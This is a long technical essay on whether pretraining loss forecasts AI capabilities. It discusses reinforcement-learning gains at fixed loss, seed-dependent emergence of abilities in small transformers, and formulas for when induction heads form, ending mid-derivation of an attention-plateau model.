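Pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers now put a large effort into this stage. This is the most serious objection to forecasting abilities from loss, and it would remain even if OpenAI had measured the loss perfectly.

Models with similar loss can differ in capability. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close in loss on OpenAI's curve despite nearly three years between them, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but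 capability scores of 127 and 149.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, reached the same conclusion from the company's own models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But according to Techkoll's report on the same post, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, with almost no change in loss.

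Ivanov measured the size of this effect in the 19 open-weight reasoning models, which had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted the formula

capability score = a × loss + b × release date + c

to their scores on the Epoch index, after adjusting the losses for differences in tokenizers. The constant b is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. Ivanov divides one figure by the other and concludes that capability at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

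The formula, which uses loss and date, accounted for 90 percent of the variation in existing models' scores, but Ivanov did not use it to forecast new ones. The date also stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning and any gains from pretraining that the loss didn't capture. Fits to a single developer's models gave quite different percentages, although the 52 percent figure was within their wide error ranges. Ivanov is unsure whether that figure applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

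A forecast based only on loss would have missed about half of the progress in this group, and one based only on release date would have predicted the same score for a weak base model and a strong one from the same month. Using both works better. The b term can raise the expected overall score by 6.9 points a year, but it is an average over many kinds of skill, so it doesn't show when models will acquire a particular ability.

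Something similar may explain why METR found no visible break in capability scores when the improvement in loss accelerated roughly sevenfold. Such a break would be expected if loss tracked ability closely, but Techkoll reports that none appeared in either the Epoch index or METR's own. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. OpenAI's gains would then have come mostly from better use of output before 2026 and more from pretraining afterward, and the total could have risen at a steady rate throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis is consistent with a remark in Pachocki's post, reported by overfeed.news, that chain-of-thought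 reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

Pachocki published the curve partly to support a proposal for pacing AI development. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Loss suits this purpose in some ways, because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone knows what the model can do. But a limit on loss would encourage developers to seek larger gains from reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes in summarizing Anthropic's reply, has alignment problems of its own. If Ivanov's estimate carries over to the leading closed models, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers might also find ways to raise the measured loss without weakening the model. Ivanov gives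 the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Nobody yet has a tested method for setting a limit, since that requires knowing which dangerous abilities appear at which loss.

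## The same model trained with different random seeds

Knowing the loss at which an ability appears might not be enough to tell whether a particular model has it. Two models with the same design and training data can reach almost the same loss and still differ in what they can do because they started from different random seeds. Most scaling studies would miss this because they train only one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained hundreds of models, and they argue that many sudden gains with scale come from a gradual rise in the chance that a training run produces the ability.

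### Addition and counting beyond the trained length

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues mainly used small transformers and two synthetic tasks. In the counting task, a model gets two numbers and writes out every whole number from the first to the second. Given 5 and 9, it should write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The training sequences had lengths of up to 30, and the test sequences had a length of 60.

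In the addition task, each digit comes with a marker for its place in the number, and the model writes the answer backwards. For 34 + 28 it writes 2 and then 6. This order suits a model that produces one token at a time, because each new digit depends only on two digits of the question and a carry. The markers help the model find those two digits. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40.

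A model can do well at the trained lengths with a method that fails on longer sequences, so the tests measure whether it learned a rule that also works on those. Earlier work had suggested that this depends partly on chance. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained ten models on sums of up to 40 digits, changing only the initial weights. All ten reached a training loss near zero and solved sums of the trained lengths perfectly, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training data also changed the results.

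Ten runs are too few to show how such results are distributed. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size for addition and 250 for counting. They varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately.

### How one seed gives a smooth curve and another a jump

The researchers first plotted their results as in an ordinary scaling study, following one seed number from the smallest model to the largest. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumped and had the highest breakthroughness, BIG-bench's measure of suddenness, while the curve for seed 205 rose steadily and had the highest linearity. Both seeds used the same data and training settings.

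Zhao and colleagues point out that the initial weights a seed produces at one model size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. Following seed 93 across sizes is therefore like picking one run at random from each size. These two curves were also the most extreme of 250.

Some curves jump and others are smooth because, at many sizes, the runs' scores fell into two clusters, one of failures and one of successes. A curve jumps when the run at one size is in the low cluster and the run at the next size is in the high one. It is smooth when both runs are in the same cluster, because scores within each cluster change only gradually with size.

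Suppose a failed run scores 0, a successful run scores 1, and the chance of success rises from 0.4 at one model size to 0.6 at the next.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance of scoring 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Most common score | 0 | 1 |

The mean score rises by only 0.2, but the most common score goes from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). If a researcher trains one model of each size, there is a 36 percent chance that the score rises from 0 to 1, a 16 percent chance that it falls from 1 to 0, and a 48 percent chance that it stays the same.

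The addition results followed this pattern. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20 percent of the longer sums exactly right. The most common score rose sharply, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

They also suggest that the average of a few seeds will usually be close to the most common score. That seems doubtful when the chance of success is near one half. If three runs each have a 0.4 chance of success, all three get the same result only 28 percent of the time. Otherwise their average is 0.33 or 0.67, even though each run scores either 0 or 1.

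On counting, the mean accuracy of four-layer models fell and then rose again as the models got wider. Successful runs, defined here as those with more than 50 percent accuracy, kept improving throughout, so the mean fell because fewer runs succeeded. For example, if the success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5 while the accuracy of successful runs rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and failed runs score 0, the overall mean drops from 0.56 to 0.45. Something similar might explain why scores on some language-model benchmarks fall with scale and then recover, but checking this would require many seeds at each model size.

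### Why two clusters remain under a continuous score

A 40-digit sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so all-or-nothing scoring could in principle have created the clusters. Zhao and colleagues checked this with a continuous measure based on the worst mistake in each answer:

error = average over all test sequences of (the highest loss on any token in the sequence)

Suppose two models differ only slightly on the hardest digit of a sum. One gives the right digit a probability of 0.45 and a wrong digit 0.55, and the other does the reverse. Exact match scores the first as a failure and the second as a success, but their losses on that digit are 0.80 and 0.60. If most runs were like these two, the clusters would merge when measured by loss.

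On addition, the runs also formed two clusters by loss at the model sizes where they had formed two by accuracy. The failed runs were therefore giving at least one correct digit a very low probability, rather than narrowly missing the threshold. A probability of 0.001, for instance, means a loss of 6.9.

The measure uses the worst token because an average over the whole answer would hide errors on a single token. In Zhou's experiments with 100-digit sums, more than 90 percent of the errors were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs with almost no correct answers. But using the worst token also makes runs look more different than they are over most of an answer, since one wrong digit is enough to put a model in the high-error group. The evidence from counting is also weaker, because the failed runs formed a broad hump in the continuous measure instead of a tight cluster.

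### Minimum capacity and the scale of the jump

The success rate changed gradually over most sizes, but the cluster of successes appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues compared the scores at each size with those of the largest models using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On addition, the distance fell sharply when models reached three layers, or two heads per layer in the experiments on width. At those sizes, some runs did well on the longer sums, and few had intermediate scores.

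Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. The most common result changed from failure to success only at a larger size. Someone who trains one model per size will probably notice the ability near that larger size and may conclude that smaller models can't have it. If 10 percent of runs succeed just above the minimum capacity, a single run there will fail nine times out of ten.

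Failures in every run don't prove that a size is too small. If the true success rate were 1.5 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance that all 200 runs failed. The addition runs also stopped after at most 30,000 steps, and some small models might have needed longer. The exact number of layers is also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper lists two-layer models among those with the clearest split on addition. One-layer models on the counting task provide stronger evidence of a real limit. They were almost perfect at the trained length, but none could count further, however wide they were.

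### The test on Qwen models

Zhao and colleagues then looked for clusters in real language models, using the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output head, which converts the model's final vector into next-token probabilities, with random values. Then they trained the whole model further on a mix of English news text and practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They varied the share of MMLU questions and trained 80 seeds per mixture for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one.

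They expected the seed to matter because skills compete for a small model's limited capacity, and the initial weights and data order influence which skills it learns. MMLU results formed clusters, and measuring MMLU loss revealed some that did not show up in accuracy, especially among weak models trained on 5 percent MMLU data. The distribution of training loss across 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so it did not separate runs that differed clearly on MMLU. This is a problem for forecasting abilities from training loss.

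This experiment is a limited substitute for pretraining many models from scratch, because every run inherited the original Qwen model's knowledge and most of its layers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden part of MMLU gains to the answer format, which requires the model to give the letter of the right option.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied how models answer multiple-choice questions, including the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Attention in one to three middle layers selected the answer letter, and later layers raised its probability. Resetting only the last attention layer and the output head may therefore have left the selection mechanism intact. If so, the clusters reflect whether a run reconnected an existing skill to its output, which is probably easier than learning the skill from scratch.

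*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that models learn the answer format suddenly during full pretraining. The researchers trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. On standard MMLU, the models averaged 25.9 percent, about the same as guessing. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters, the same models averaged 37.5 percent, so they had learned some answers but couldn't give them as letters. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same data suddenly improved on the lettered version at about 800 billion tokens, in both accuracy and a continuous score. But that was only one run, and all ten smaller models stopped training before any such jump, so neither result can show whether the seed determines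 which models learn the format.

### Two grammar rules

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of inherited knowledge by training transformers from scratch on artificial English sentences, including examples of turning statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim is barking" becomes "Is the dog that can swim barking?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim is barking?" The question examples in training fitted both rules, so only the test could show which rule a model had learned. Other training sentences, which the models just had to copy, favored one rule or the other to varying degrees.

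When 90 percent of those sentences favored the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70 percent accuracy. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they consistently applied the simpler rule. More capacity made the models more consistent in applying a rule, but it was not always the correct one.

A histogram of 80 scores can have two peaks by chance, so Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The split between the two rules was statistically significant. The experiment used an artificial grammar and small networks, so it complements the Qwen test but does not replace repeated pretraining on ordinary text.

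### How much seeds matter in larger models

Average scores vary much less between seeds than the synthetic tasks would suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 Pythia runs on four benchmarks and found only two outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. Madaan's ten 7-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on HellaSwag, 0.5 on GSM8K and 1.8 on HumanEval. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu (2025) found more variation in *Physics of Language Models*, where the seed could move the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models by 2 to 4 points.

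A steady average score, like a smooth loss curve, can hide a large difference in one ability. In the Pythia runs, models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. At the end of training, agreement between pairs of seeds was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The benchmarks also need to be at the right difficulty to reveal two clusters, because there is only one cluster if every run has an ability or none does. Baherwani and colleagues tested single abilities and found that some small Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten seeds did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models may depend just as much on luck for harder abilities that are just starting to appear at their size. No published experiment has trained enough large models from scratch to test this.

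In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between seeds also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run, so one run is enough for a rough estimate of ordinary seed noise. The researchers' forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores also tended to have larger errors on noisier benchmarks. But small fluctuations in a successful run can't be used to estimate how many other runs would have failed.

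The seed can also affect results in training after pretraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed when finetuning a 35-billion-parameter model moved the score about twice as much as the 3.4 points expected from the choice of test questions. Scores varied less across seeds for reinforcement learning on code in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), where the standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion.

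Some effects of the pretraining seed show up only after finetuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, then finetuned them to calculate angles. Each finetuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The models' pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Fifteen models reached 30 percent, but only two of them were among the 27 with the lowest loss.

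Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representation raised their accuracy to 28 and 27 percent, while training them to imitate its outputs didn't help. Measuring the representations before finetuning gave some indication of which runs would do well. The top tenth of models on that measure included 7 of the 15 good ones, which is far better than chance but not reliable enough to predict a single run.

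### Forecasting the chance of success

When the random seed determines whether a model acquires an ability, a forecast should give a probability, because an average score would be misleading. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) gives an example from finetuning RoBERTa-large, an older language model. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the passing mark, and several of those were near chance. The mean fell between the two groups, where almost no run scored. The paper proposes reporting a failure rate instead, which is the chance that a run with a given training recipe will miss a stated score on a stated test.

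Estimating that rate takes many runs. Even if ten out of ten runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A developer can seldom afford even two runs of its largest model, so it would have to measure success rates at smaller sizes and extrapolate. Zhao's results make this plausible, because the success rate often rose gradually, but Zhao did not use the smaller models to predict the success rate of a larger model before training it.

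Repeated small runs could still provide an early warning. If 5 percent of small models acquire a dangerous ability, a single run will probably miss it, but ten runs have a 40 percent chance of including at least one success, and fifty have a 92 percent chance. With a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the training tokens, each small run takes a hundredth of the large model's compute, so fifty would use half as much compute as the large run. If the small models are below the minimum capacity for the ability, even fifty runs would give no warning.

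## When induction heads form

Nearly every transformer language model with at least two layers acquires induction heads early in pretraining. Changing the random seed shifts the timing only slightly, less than it does for some other abilities. Induction heads are also one of the few sudden gains for which researchers have a formula that gives the training step.

### A circuit of two heads

An induction head continues a pattern of the form A B … A by predicting B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) identifies these heads by running models on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so a model that predicts the second half correctly must be copying from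 the first.

The copying takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds a mark to each position that records which token came just before. The position of B now carries the mark "after A".
2. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head, in a later layer, compares A with the marks at all earlier positions. The best match is at B.
3. The induction head puts most of its attention on B and copies it to the output, which makes B more probable as the next token.

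Neither head achieves much alone. Without the marks, a head that searches for A can find only the first A, not the useful token after it. The marks, in turn, need an induction head to use them to look up a continuation. A single-layer model normally can't build the circuit, because the marks have to be in place before another head can search them.

This dependence could make learning sudden. Suppose each head has a strength between 0 and 1, and the benefit of the circuit is the product of the two strengths. When both strengths are 0.1, the model gets 1 percent of the full benefit. At 0.5 it gets 25 percent, and at 0.9 it gets 81 percent. Training strengthens each head in proportion to how much that would lower the loss, which depends on how strong the other head is. Both heads therefore improve very slowly at first, then faster as the other head gets stronger.

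### Training with part of the circuit supplied

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this kind of explanation on a synthetic task. The model gets two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, then a third image that matches one of the two, and has to give the matching label. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so the model can find the answer only in the context.

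The researchers used two-layer attention-only transformers, which lack the MLP layers that process each position separately in an ordinary transformer. The models soon learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 percent accuracy, and then stopped improving for a while. When induction heads formed, the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the circuit held at their correct values from the first step, so the model had to learn only the rest. They call this method clamping.

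| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Marks, matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Marks | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Marks and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Marks and matching | Copying | Smooth |
| Marks and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

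The jump disappeared only when a single part was left to learn. Earlier explanations focused on marking and matching, and treated copying as easy. Including copying as a third part makes the early benefit even smaller. If each part has a strength of 0.1, the product is 0.001, compared with 0.01 for two parts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the same division into three parts. It describes a small transformer's training with 19 quantities, three of which grew large, and those three do the marking, matching and copying. When the researchers let only those three change, the loss followed nearly the same course.

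An easier, partial solution may also prolong a plateau. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the one before it, under rules that differed for each sequence. The models first predicted from how often single tokens had appeared in the context, then switched rapidly to using how often pairs had appeared. The paper found evidence that the simpler method delayed the better one.

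Clamping also shows which part of the circuit delays the others. Singh and colleagues found that using more characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump in the full model. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, though they didn't test this. Each part alone took far less time to learn than the whole circuit, so researchers might be able to use short experiments on the parts to predict how new data would shift the jump.

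### The evidence in language models

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and the full-scale ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, they subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th. A model that uses the extra context well has a much lower loss on the later token.

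Early in training, the gap in loss between token positions 50 and 500, a measure of in-context learning, was less than 0.15 nats. It grew to about 0.4 nats within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. At a gap of 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models formed none, and their in-context learning never improved much.

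Unlike the arrival of a rare skill, the change affected enough tokens in the other models to leave a bump in the loss curve, a short period when the loss fell faster than it had just before. Most of the improvement was on repeated text. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

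Two things that happen together may have a common cause. Around this time, models might learn a general ability to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and several other useful mechanisms at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore intervened in two ways.

They first changed the architecture so that the key at each position, which other tokens' queries are compared with, became an adjustable blend of that token's key and the previous token's. Each key could then include information about the previous token without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

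They also removed single heads from trained models and measured the effect. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Results for small models with MLP layers are harder to interpret, because removing a head also disrupts whatever the MLP layers do with its output. Removing one head at a time can also understate that head's importance. In Singh's experiments, deleting the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the weaker ones compensated.

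The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did no such removals on the full-scale models and had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, mostly at doubling intervals, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads that also matched words across languages or lines built on the same template. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they don't make it plausible that the heads account for most in-context learning at that size.

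A loss gap between two positions also differs from success on few-shot prompts, the format in which most of the BIG-bench jumps appeared. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that heads other than induction heads matter most for few-shot learning. A forecast of when induction heads form therefore does not predict when a model will learn tasks from examples.

Newer causal evidence comes from changing the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training samples most strengthened induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models with up to 10 percent of the samples removed or duplicated. The heads formed later when influential samples were removed and earlier when they were duplicated, while the same changes to random samples had almost no effect. In-context learning moved in the same direction each time.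 The samples could also have taught the models other ways to use context, and the researchers acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible.

### A formula for the training step

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to calculate the point of emergence from settings that a developer chooses before training. Their formula is

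steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size, the number of sequences in each training step, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. To find when induction heads formed, the researchers measured how much attention the best head gave to the token it should copy. They fitted three connected straight lines to this score over training and took the first bend, where the score starts to climb, as the time of formation.

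They fitted the formula to 35 models. Twenty-nine were GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English web text. The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Training steps ranged from about 500 tokens to 2 million tokens.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps, from the formula | Steps, observed | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
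| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The observed values are averages over three seeds. At a context size of 1,024, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 puts 32 times as many tokens into each step. Induction heads then form after about a quarter as many steps but eight times as many tokens.

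This happens because both exponents are below 1. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23 percent, but each step has twice as many tokens, so total tokens rise by 55 percent. Doubling the context size cuts the steps by 35 percent and raises total tokens by 30 percent. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, so each step accomplishes more. But the estimate improves less as the batch grows, and a model still needs many steps to build the circuit.

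Model size had no detectable effect on the step at which induction heads form. By the 6ND formula, a model with 100 times as many parameters uses 100 times as much compute to reach the same step, so training compute alone would be a poor predictor of this step. The evidence is coarse for models above 350 million parameters. These are all Pythia models with the same batch and context sizes, for which the formula for this step gives about 390. The nearest checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512, too far apart to reveal a moderate effect of size.

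Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens. This correlation is inflated because the number of tokens per step is known in advance and enters both sides of the comparison. Their cross-validation is a fairer test. They fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the steps for the other seven, repeating this five times. The formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the step.

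In the table, the formula's prediction is 37 percent too low for a batch of 16 and a context of 2,048, and about 34 percent too high for a batch of 128 and a context of 1,024. The typical variation between seeds was 16 percent or less, so it can't explain errors this large. The formula is accurate enough for choosing roughly where in a run to save extra checkpoints, but not for predicting the exact step when induction heads form.

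### Repeated pairs in the data

The formula predicts a training step at which induction heads form for any batch size and context size, even when the heads never form. None formed at context sizes of 4, 8 or 16, probably because such short sequences rarely contain the same pair of tokens twice. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish two properties of the data: frequency, the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence, and reliability, how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

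In "the cat sat and the cat ran to the door", with one token per word, three of the ten tokens are repeats: the second "the", the second "cat" and the third "the". Frequency is 0.3. Only the second "the" is followed by the same token as in its previous occurrence, so reliability is one third.

The researchers trained 60 models with a context of 64 on artificial text that followed the word-pair statistics of English but had set values of both properties. Induction heads formed on one side of a fairly clear boundary:

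reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10 percent of tokens are repeats, about 37 percent of those repeats must be followed by the same token as before for induction heads to form. If 90 percent are repeats, 16 percent is enough. Reliability matters more than frequency because copying helps only when the pair recurs. Near the boundary between forming and not forming, other properties of the data also mattered. In one setting, heads formed only when a few tokens were very common and tokens fell into categories whose members behaved alike, as words do in natural language.

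The boundary doesn't carry over directly to real text. In 64-token stretches of the researchers' web text, frequency averages 0.17 and reliability 0.07, while the boundary would require a reliability of about 0.30. Yet models trained on that text with a context of 64 tokens did form induction heads. A likely reason is that repetition in real text is uneven, so some passages have much more of it than the average. Chen and colleagues found that the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and even strings of meaningless characters.

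Those samples affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed. Chen and colleagues found them spread evenly through the training data, so the jump didn't come from a sudden increase in repetitive text. Heads kept strengthening when 95 percent of the samples were masked during the period when heads normally form, and models with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar scores. This suggests that a forecaster who knows only the general kind of text can expect the heads to form, but needs to know how repetitive the text is to predict when. In Aoyama's experiments, by contrast, changing the share of sequences with a repeated pair altered how steeply the score climbed but had no significant effect on when the climb began. The two studies altered the data in different ways, and neither provides a repetition term to add to the formula.

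### How far the forecast reaches

The formula predicts the step at which a head's attention begins to change. The ability to complete a repeated random sequence comes later, and Aoyama and colleagues fitted separate constants for it. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, those constants put the first rise in accuracy at about 9,200 steps, compared with 2,800 for the change in attention. Someone who watches only the model's answers would therefore notice the new skill only after more than three times as many steps. With either set of constants, the formula doesn't predict how accurate the model will become.

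All the tests were also limited to the fitted range. Each round of cross-validation left out seven models with settings similar to those of the other 28. The researchers used one peak learning rate for all the models they trained, and nobody registered a prediction before training a new model.

Olsson's small models provide a rough check of the formula outside the range used to fit it. They had a context of 8,192 tokens, four times the longest in the fit, and about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch of about 128 sequences. The formula predicts that induction heads form at around 370 million tokens. Olsson and colleagues observed the change between about 1 and 3 billion, roughly three to eight times later. This gap is not clear evidence against the formula, because the data and the way of dating the change were different, and Olsson's learning rate was still rising for the first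 1.5 billion tokens. But it shows how far off the formula could be for a training setup unlike those used to fit it.

Few other models have checkpoints early enough for a better test. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three models with about a billion active parameters each. The first public checkpoint comes at 2 billion tokens for one and 20 billion for another, probably after the heads had begun to form. In the third, Pythia 1B, the head that ended up strongest gave the correct token only about 4 times the baseline attention at step 512. By step 1,000, at least one head gave it 125 times the baseline. These measurements are compatible with a climb that starts near step 390, but Pythia 1B was one of the models used in the fit.

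Xu also found that the heads that first perform induction are often not the ones that perform it at the end of training. Of the heads in either set, only about a third were in both. Correctly predicting the training step at which induction heads form is therefore of little help in choosing which heads to monitor later in the run.

The starting weights also affect when induction heads form, but the formula has no term for them. *What Survives the Reset (2026)* compares a model trained from scratch with models that started from weights already trained on other data. The model trained from scratch formed induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words into training. Two of the pretrained models formed them earlier, one first trained on English and the other on sequences of parts of speech. The English model's perplexity advantage over the model trained from scratch peaked at about 30 percent,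 when only the English model of the two had induction heads, and shrank as the other caught up.

Context size may be the weakest part of the formula. A longer context puts more tokens and more repeated pairs into each step, which should help induction heads form earlier, but it also adds wrong tokens that a head could attend to. Zucchet and colleagues found that longer sequences delayed learning on a recall task that isolates this difficulty. Induction heads also seem to have formed later in some of Aoyama's long-context runs, though the researchers aren't sure that harder retrieval was the cause. If it was, the exponent of 0.62 holds only up to some context length. Beyond that length, the formula would predict that heads form earlier as context grows, when they actually form later.

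## A solvable model of the plateau before attention is learned

The formula for induction heads came from fitting a curve to finished training runs. Zucchet and colleagues instead used the equations of training to calculate how long a plateau lasts in a model simple enough to solve, a single attention layer that has to find one relevant token among many. They then trained small transformers on a similar task, and then on one that requires an induction head, to see how much of the calculation still held.

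### The task and the simplified layer

Each input is a sequence of T tokens, and each token is a list of d random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d. The correct output depends only on the last token, x_T:

y* = W*x_T

W* is a fixed d × d matrix that converts the last token into the answer. The other tokens are noise. A model must therefore learn which token to use and how to convert it into the answer.

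The simplified layer computes

y = W × (weighted average of the T tokens)

where W is a matrix that training adjusts, and the weights come from applying softmax to T scores. A real transformer calculates its scores from the content and positions of the tokens. Here each position simply has its own adjustable score, so the layer gives a position the same weight whatever token is there.

At the start, all the scores are equal and W is zero. The irrelevant tokens are statistically alike, so their scores stay equal to one another, and W grows only in the direction of W*. Two numbers are then enough to describe the whole layer:

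- w measures how well the layer has learned the output map. It starts at 0 and equals √d when W matches W*.
- Δa is the lead of the relevant token's score over the others. It also starts at 0.

The weight on the relevant token is α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)), as in the earlier example of an attention head.

### Deriving the plateau

Training changes w and Δa in proportion to how much each change would lower the squared error. Leaving out two small terms that come from the irrelevant tokens, the equations are

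growth rate of w = α(√d − αw) / d

growth rate of Δa = α(1 − α) × w(√d − αw) / d

At the start, α is 1/T and w is 0, so w grows at a rate of 1/(√d·T). With 512 tokens of dimension 64, that is 1/4,096 per unit of time, where one unit is roughly one training step at a learning rate of 1. Δa doesn't grow yet, because its growth rate is proportional to w. While W is zero, the output is zero whatever the attention weights are, so changing them can't reduce the error.

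Once w is above zero, attending to the right token starts to help, so Δa grows and raises α. A higher α makes w grow faster, and a larger w makes Δa grow faster.

To estimate how long this takes, Zucchet and colleagues linearized the equations, which means keeping only the terms that matter while w and Δa are small. Writing λ for 1/(√d·T), this gives

growth rate of w = λ(1 + Δa)

growth rate of Δa = λw

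with the solution

w = sinh(λt)  and  Δa = cosh(λt) − 1

Early on, w is about λt, while Δa is only about (λt)²/2, so when w reaches 0.1, Δa is still about 0.005. Later, both grow exponentially, because sinh and cosh are combinations of e^(λt) and e^(−λt), and the e^(λt) term comes to dominate.

The loss starts at 1/2. Substituting the solution gives

loss ≈ ½ × (1 − λ sinh(2λt))

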